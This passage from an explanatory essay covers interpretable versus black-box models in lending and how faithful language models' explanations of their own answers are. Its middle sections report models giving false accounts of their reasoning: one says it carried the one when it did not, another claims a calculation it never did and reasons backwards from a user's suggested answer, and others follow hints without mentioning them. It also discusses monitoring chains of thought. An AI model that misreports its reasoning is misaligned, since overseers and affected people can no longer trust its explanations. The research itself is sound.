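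The argument also means that Bordt and colleagues' worry about the choice of model applies to interpretable models too. An interpretable model's explanation matches how the model reached its decision, but the lender could have chosen another interpretable model that would have led to different reasons, or to the applicant getting the loan.

### Is the gap in accuracy still small?

Recent comparisons on tabular data (rows of named features, as in a loan application) mostly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia patients.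 In one comparison it scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a black box built from many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a pretrained neural network. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

Other studies find that interpretable models lose only a little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 pharmaceutical tasks and found black-box ensembles more accurate, but only to a limited extent. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched the black boxes on two datasets and performed slightly worse than one of them, XGBoost, on three. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a network that shows a separate effect for each feature performed about as well as its black-box counterpart. The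 last two results need independent confirmation, because the developers of a new method may choose tests that favour it.

The newest black boxes may be harder to match. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the best method on each dataset had on average 7.8% less error than a tuned CatBoost. In one of the rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), the figure was about 21%. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the calculation as the difference between the two errors divided by the larger one. The comparison is rough because the rankings cover different methods, but it suggests that matching CatBoost is weaker evidence of matching the best models than it was a year earlier.

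Some developers try to make the newer models easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version of TabICL that bases its prediction on a weighted combination of past cases and shows the weights. Its average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.87%, compared with 83.33% for the strongest ordinary version. A lender could tell an applicant which earlier borrowers counted most in her case, but couldn't fully explain why she was compared with them, because a neural network still computes how similar they are to her.

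An interpretable model can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best on classification tasks, so a lender may have to try several. Rudin accepts the extra work because she thinks a flawed model does more harm when the stakes are high.

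### Images and language

Three rules about pixels can't identify a sparrow, so for images Rudin proposes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, the network might compare its head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training photographs, and add up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and the first such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

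This makes the last step readable, but the network also learns what counts as similar. A person can see that it matched two throats, but not whether it relied on their colour or on one of the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. For images, the network therefore only partly meets Rudin's standard of a model that explains itself.

Language is harder still, and no interpretable model performs nearly as well as the large language models people now use. The closest attempts are networks whose developers force most of the weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers looked for the smallest part of a network that could perform each of several simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. Removing them severely damaged performance, which is good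 evidence that the networks used them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In sparse networks, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had a meaning that people could state and test, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary network. But the sparse networks keep only some of the ability to handle language, and someone who understood every weight might still not understand how thousands of them combine.

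Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples came from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her remedy, using interpretable models instead, works best where people have already defined meaningful features, as in most lending. A lender that wants software to read applicants' letters has no interpretable model that can do it as well as a black box.

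### Must regulators give something up?

Rao argues from the mathematics that no system of regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error in the explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The proof treats unrestricted capability as unlimited Kolmogorov complexity. Once a model is too complex for a person to understand, the complexity gap theorem implies that every readable imitation differs from it somewhere. To show that the error is more than negligible, the proof relies on a weak result, which guarantees only that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs.

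For a yes-or-no decision, the smallest possible difference between two outputs is 1, so the worst error is 1 if the explanation gets even one possible applicant wrong, though the average error could still be one in a billion. For a score that can take any value, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the result sets no limit on the error. This difference also doesn't increase with the model's complexity, although the proof assumes that it does. Rao has shown that the three aims conflict if "negligible" means no disagreement on any possible input, but hasn't shown that they conflict if it means rare or small disagreements.

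The laws described earlier don't require a readable approximation of the whole model. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a decision, and in the EU a counterfactual may be enough. Both kinds of explanation can be accurate even when the model is very complex.

The theorem is a better argument against laws that demand "full explainability" without defining it. Rao recommends that regulators specify the purpose of an explanation, the cases it must cover and the error they will accept, with stricter limits for riskier uses. A rule for lenders might require a surrogate to agree with the model on 99% of real loan applications. The rule would also need a test of whether the surrogate uses the same features as the model, because Rao's measures of error compare only outputs.

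Rudin would regulate the choice of model instead. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder measure, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then see how much accuracy a lender gains by using a model its applicants can't read, and decide whether the gain justifies using it.

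## Can a language model give the reasons for its own answers?

A lender that wants software to read applicants' letters will probably use a large language model, and the same model can write the refusal and explain it. It might write, "I recommended refusal because the applicant missed two payments and her letter doesn't explain them." This is a self-explanation, a language model's statement of why it gave an answer. It reads like a loan officer's reason and comes from the system that made the decision, not from a separate program such as LIME, but it could still be false.

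### How a model writes its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose the lender asks for the decision first. The model writes "refuse", and the lender asks why. The model now continues a text that contains the application, the word "refuse" and the question. It writes the explanation as it writes any other text, after training on many examples of people explaining refusals. Nothing in this procedure forces the explanation to match the calculation that produced "refuse". A different language model could continue the same text with an equally convincing explanation of a decision it never made. A model can give fluent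 reasons because it has learned how people explain themselves, so fluency is no evidence that the reasons are faithful.

The model keeps stored results from its calculations on the earlier text, and it can use them while it writes the explanation. Researchers have to test whether it does so.

In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. It might write a page about the application and then "refuse", using that page as part of the text from which it calculates the answer. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't. But the model's calculations may have favoured refusal from the start, in which case it might have refused whatever the page said.

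Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a true account of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticizes this habit and reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed presented chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in fields where mistakes can be fatal, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes self-explanation as a modern continuation of MYCIN's explanations, although a language model, unlike MYCIN, has no written rules to show.

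### Adding 36 and 59

An explanation can be plausible, or believable to its readers, without being faithful. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers. To measure faithfulness, they have to look inside the model or change something and see what happens.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the one and then add the tens.

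When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but false. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of calculating. If so, its mistake resembles human confabulation, in which people give the cause that common sense suggests.

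The researchers found that reasoning written before an answer isn't always faithful either. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps were faithful, because its internal activity showed it working out the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers saw no sign of one. They then told it that a user had got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to reach it. In the square-root problem, the steps led to the right result whatever answer the researchers suggested.

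Even for short prompts, this method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the model could have calculated the cosine without the method detecting it. The addition result is stronger because the researchers found the calculation the model used.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside the model, by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If a model switches to the suggested answer when the cue is present, the cue must have influenced it. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic used hints to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought, and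 again found chains that left out a hint the model had used. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude from such work in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their decisions.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, though to very different degrees. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families with hints that simply gave an answer. Dhoot took how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

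Dhoot also tested hints that a model had to work out before using, and the models chose the hinted answers about as often as they did with no hint. This matches an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks. But it is only weak evidence that reasoning is faithful on harder tasks, because if the models hardly used the difficult hints, the test can't show whether they would have mentioned them.

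Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues that hint tests exaggerate the problem. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. And a hint can influence the answer through the chain even if the chain never mentions it. For example, a note in the lender's file that reads "the branch manager has doubts about this one" might lead the model to write a paragraph that dwells on the missed payments, which then leads it to refuse.

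In that case the written reasoning did produce the refusal. But the applicant would still have good grounds for complaint, because the explanation leaves out the manager's note, which she would most want to dispute. Zaman's result shows that a chain of reasoning can contribute to an answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without such hints, at relatively low rates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that nobody should take everything in a chain at face value, but its experiments suggest that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad that helps the model with long tasks, not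 as a narrative of everything the model did.

### Tasks that need the scratchpad

Written reasoning is more likely to be informative if the model can't reach the answer without it. For example, someone who wants to know where a ball hidden under one of five cups ends up after 200 swaps usually has to follow the swaps in order. A language model does many calculations in parallel for each token, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a chain of thought removes this limit, because the model can write down an intermediate result and start the next step from there. Tasks with many dependent steps should therefore require written reasoning.

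*Ceiling of a Task* (Fan and Xiao, 2026) turns this idea into theorems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a shallow calculation, one with few dependent steps, can reach, and calls a task serial if its ceiling is below 100%. The paper proves that for any serial task and any model of this type, however it was trained, replacing the chain with filler text lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below. It also proves that the model needs only one shallow calculation to get from the finished chain to the answer, so all of the step-by-step work happens in the chain.

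They then tested open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Scrambling its tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling whole sentences did not reduce it. The models evidently needed the content of the sentences. But a human reader would struggle to follow a proof with its sentences shuffled, so the models seem to have used the finished chain more as a list of results than as an argument. This fits METR's comparison with a scratchpad.

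These findings probably offer little reassurance about credit decisions. Weighing income, debt and missed payments takes few steps that depend on one another, so a model could reach its decision without written reasoning and then write reasoning that had no effect on it. The range of tasks that need written reasoning may also be shrinking. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning roughly that overseers are less able to tell from its reasoning what it is doing.

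### Predicting a model from its explanations

Even if an explanation leaves out part of the process, it may reveal how the model will treat similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base a test on this idea:

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
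3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case and its answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers give the first model the new case and check the predictions.

Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

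Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them. The explanations remove 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the measure is 0.25.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead. This comes close to the test Zerilli proposed for machine explanations, but Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors and had no human decision-makers for comparison.

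A model's explanations of its own answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers made this comparison because any sensible explanation might help, including a guess by an outsider. The result is good evidence that a self-explanation contains something specific to the model that wrote it.

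But some explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers define as leading all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest model in the group and 6% to 9% of the time for the larger commercial ones. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education as when they didn't, whereas differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task, and that their explanations weren't covering up prejudice.

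Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten models the harder task of making a small edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Larger models succeeded much more often. A lender could have a model draft counterfactual explanations for refused applicants in this way. It should then run the model on each edited application before sending the explanation, since the model may be wrong about what would change its decision.

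### Training a model to report on itself

If training on human writing leads models to give human explanations, training on facts about the models themselves might lead to better explanations. Li and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question about a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B: what kinds of text activate a given internal pattern, how altering part of the internal activity changes the output, and how deleting part of the input changes the answer. They used existing research tools to produce the training answers, so the trained models can also learn those tools' mistakes.

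For the questions about internal patterns, another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when it described its own patterns. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, scored 70.3 after the same training, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored 74.1 at best. A method that asked Llama-3.1-8B for descriptions without this training scored 40.1.

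Li and colleagues interpret this as "privileged access", meaning that a model can explain its own workings better than another model can. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1 at explaining it, no worse than its own score. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal patterns, which a close relative also has. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the model that gives the explanations but not the model it describes.

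Because of that change, a model trained this way could simply be memorising facts about how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a test for this. Suppose that before training, a hint changes a model's answer from A to B, and the training examples describe this effect. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint. The correct report is now that the hint makes no difference, which was not in any training example. If a model's reports match its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, they must depend on something about its present state. The paper calls this introspective coupling and reports that it occurs.

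*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether the skill carries over to new situations. The researchers made many edits to ordinary prompts, recorded how each edit changed a model's behaviour, and trained models to predict these changes. The trained models also did substantially better on hint tests, which were not part of the training. The paper doesn't claim that they did so by introspection, since a model could also predict itself as a well-informed outsider would, from general knowledge of how language models behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that fits this explanation. Models were no better at guessing their own temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, than at guessing other models' temperatures.

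This doesn't matter much to a refused applicant, since an accurate prediction is useful to her wherever it comes from. It matters more to a developer who hopes a model can report things nobody could discover by testing it from outside.

### What a model can put into words

A language model may be able to report some of its internal activity but not the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the reportable part in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 varied texts. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. The paper calls the activity made up of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical tool that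 measures how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport silently and then name it. The internal activity pattern for "soccer" was present before the model answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". The model's answer therefore came from this internal activity and wasn't made up afterwards.

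They next divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which was only 6% or 7% of the total by one measure, and the rest. When they swapped only the part inside for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest with the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials. So most of what the model represented about a concept had almost no effect on what it reported.

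A model can also use information that it doesn't report. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes another experiment, in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Whatever kept it writing in Spanish was separate from what it reported about the language.

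The researchers also removed all the contents of the J-space. The model's multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but it still wrote fluently, judged whether texts were positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before. A quick judgment about a loan application may be more like these tasks than like multi-step reasoning. If so, the model could make that judgment mostly through activity it can't report. This might also be why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added numbers, but nobody has shown this, because that study used a different model and method.

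Asking for an explanation can also change what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in its J-space only when they asked it to name the part of speech. Asking a model why it refused a loan may likewise bring concepts into its J-space that were not there when it made the decision.

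The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which probably excludes many of the concepts a lender uses. Anthropic developed it and used it to study its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. Others are using related methods to check written reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) read a model's internal activity at every token of its chain of thought and train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

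### Can a stated reason bind the model?

Giving a reason commits a person to treating similar cases alike, and Peters argues that the pressure to honor that commitment helps to make her reasons true. An example from Mayne and colleagues shows what happens without that pressure. GPT-5.2 had to decide what a vehicle should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

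The model answered each case separately, so it presumably had no record of its principle when it answered the second. A chain of thought could constrain a single answer, as Fan and Xiao's results suggest it does in mathematics, without influencing the next conversation.

A lender could test for both kinds of binding. To test a single answer, it could leave the application unchanged but edit the chain, for instance by reversing "the missed payments outweigh her steady income", and let the model finish. If the model still rejects the application, the written reason wasn't binding.

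Testing whether stating a reason makes a model follow it in later decisions takes more work. In a hypothetical example, the lender collects 100 refusals in which the model named missed payments as decisive. It removes the missed payments from each file and submits the files in new conversations. The model approves 70, and that number measures how accurate the explanations were. The lender then submits the same files with the model's earlier statement included, and the model approves 85, so the statement led to 15 more approvals.

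The lender would also need to present the reason as a colleague's note, because a language model may follow whatever its prompt contains. It could also borrow from the choice-blindness experiments by inserting a reason that the model never gave, such as a short time at the current address. If applicants who have lived at their address longer then do better than before, the model is sticking to a stated reason that had nothing to do with the original decision. As with people, the reason would really influence later decisions and make them consistent, but that would not make the first explanation true.

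Developers can use training to create a more lasting link between what a model says about its conduct and how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct, but never on the conduct itself. Afterwards it behaved dishonestly less often, even without interruptions. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in the J-space during these tasks, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. This effect is close to what Peters describes in people, although it came from training rather than the risk of being caught out.

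That experiment concerned general principles, and a lender can't retrain its model after every letter. But it could put the earlier letter in the applicant's file, so that the model's input includes it when she reapplies. The test with the 100 refusals would measure whether the model then keeps to the reason it gave.

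## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Suppose a loan officer reads a model's recommendation and the reasons for it. The reasons may help her understand the model, so that she can predict its scores. They may also make her trust it more, help her make better lending decisions, or help an applicant she turns down contest the refusal. Each of these four effects can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one. For example, an officer who trusts a bad model more because its explanations are clear will make worse decisions.

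### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people understand and use a model better when it is readable. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. The model used two of these facts for some people and all eight for others, and half of each group could see its weights.

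Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. The published test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. By this test, a short, readable model is easier to understand.

Understanding the model didn't help people use it, though. Participants with the readable two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than others followed an eight-feature black box. For ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow it, since their own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

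Participants also had to price an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who saw no weights, even though seeing it could have helped them notice the problem. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and was about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

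The likely cause is information overload. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those with readable models then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the difference between readable and black-box models. A lender could do the same by asking loan officers to write down their own estimate before they see the score, and by flagging unusual files.

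The participants were laypeople, recruited online and paid a few dollars, who checked one prediction at a time. The researchers who noticed the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia project were experts examining a whole model for faults. Readable weights are probably more useful for finding faults in a model than for checking individual predictions.

People's own ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the questionnaires didn't test whether participants could predict the system's next answer. In the first apartment experiment, people with the readable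 two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-feature black box did in theirs (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they didn't rely on it more.

### Decisions made with a machine

A person working with an AI system should ideally do better than either would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations hadn't shown this. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI system. But the system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so letting it decide by itself would have given the best results.

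Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights on the influential words in a review or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

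People with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone in every condition. Explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accepting a wrong answer from a machine is called over-reliance.

An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. A loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 84 right decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 8 of the wrong ones, which again makes 84. If the economy changes so that only 60 of the 100 recommendations are right, and she accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, she makes 78 right decisions without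 explanations and 73 with them.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Doctors know more about their task than online participants do, so they might get more from an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to identify the cause. Each clinician was assigned to see predictions from an ordinary model and from models that were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

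Two other experiments allow a similar comparison. The review of medical imaging describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation based on the image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases. Some had no help, some saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, and some saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

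The table gives the change in the doctors' accuracy compared with working without AI, in percentage points.

| Experiment | AI's answer only | Answer with explanation | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 (before rounding) |
| Neurosurgeons | +5.2 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | +5.0 | +12.2 | +7.2 |

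Explanations didn't protect the clinicians from the biased models, although regulators have suggested them as a safeguard against faulty ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-point gain runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave part of the damage. The neurosurgeons' extra 0.8 points weren't statistically significant either.

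The radiologists' gain of 7.2 points is much larger, but the explanations may not account for all of it. GPT-4 got 80% of the diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% otherwise. That difference alone could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

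Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors, but their figures barely support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the standard answer. Another group saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis and its justification were wrong, this group followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. These percentages are based on very few cases, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 wrong when it reasoned step by step.

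*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a user study on diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, hints at a better result. Participants who saw explanations lost more confidence after a wrong prediction, and gained more after a right one, than those who saw only the prediction. A useful explanation should have this effect, but the measurements were too imprecise to establish it.

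### When checking takes little effort

Over-reliance may be partly a choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people check a machine's answer only when the effort seems worthwhile. In the experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the task was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. People used the explanations less and over-relied more when the researchers made them harder to understand. A larger bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. Participants were also willing to give up some of their pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

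An explanation should therefore help most if checking it takes less work than making the decision from scratch. Checking a line drawn through a maze is easier than solving the maze, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review save little work, because a reader who wants to know whether the reviewer liked the beer still has to read the rest of the review. This might be why explanations added so little for Bansal's participants, though the experiment didn't test it.

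A loan officer can easily check "two missed payments, in March and June" against the bank's records. She can't do the same with a chart of 200 attributions, and if she has 60 files to review that day, she will probably accept the model's score. A lender that wants her to catch errors should give her reasons she can check quickly and enough time to check them.

### Trust after losing in court

People affected by a decision usually have no say in it, and researchers have mostly measured their trust. In a 2026 study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

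A press release from UCD Smurfit School, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, the emotional side of that confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The changes are sizeable, but even people who got an explanation leaned towards appealing.

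The release mentions no version of the study in which the ruling was wrong, so the published figures can't show whether explanations made people trust sound rulings more than unsound ones. This matters most for the intention to appeal. Giving up saves time and money for people who had no case, but those with a good case lose their remedy. The participants were also imagining a ruling, and people who had really lost money or custody of a child might be harder to reassure.

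The Dublin researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. They estimated this share statistically and did not run a separate experiment on respect. People who trusted the court more for some other reason may also have rated it as more respectful.

Other experiments suggest a different cause. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. People seemed to rate human judges as fairer more because they thought them accurate and thorough than because they doubted that an AI judge would let people speak or understand them. If so, people may take a clear explanation partly as evidence that the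 decision is right, which would mislead them whenever a system explains its wrong decisions just as clearly.

### Reasons that serve the decision-maker

These results fit an argument in *The Case Against Explainability* that machine explanations serve the decision-maker's authority better than they serve anyone else. In law, giving reasons serves several purposes. Judges think more carefully when they must write their reasons, partly because other judges may read them. The reasons help the losing party decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. By giving them, the court also treats the losing party as a person who deserves an account of what is done to her, even when no appeal is possible. Finally, reasons strengthen the court's authority, because people accept a ruling more readily when they know its grounds.

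This argument depends largely on how a duty to give reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge who can't justify a ruling may change it, but a credit model computes the same score whether or not another program later explains it in a letter. Jurors don't have to give reasons, and the law relies instead on their deliberation with one another to restrain them. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023), a longer version of the argument, concludes that the right to an explanation is designed for human decision-makers.

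On this argument, machine explanations are also a weak basis for an appeal, because methods such as SHAP produce clues that an expert has to interpret, and a lender has little reason to give a refused applicant the most useful ones. As for respect, the shorter paper leaves open whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity.

That leaves authority, where machines may do better than people. *The Case Against Explainability* cites findings that people are more willing to comply with a computer's request if it comes with an empty justification, and that GPT-4 could explain its answers coherently even when they were wrong. It also cites a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers, which found that research on explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or declined, while research on explanations that win trust or persuade had grown sharply. A right to explanation could therefore sometimes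 do people more harm than good.

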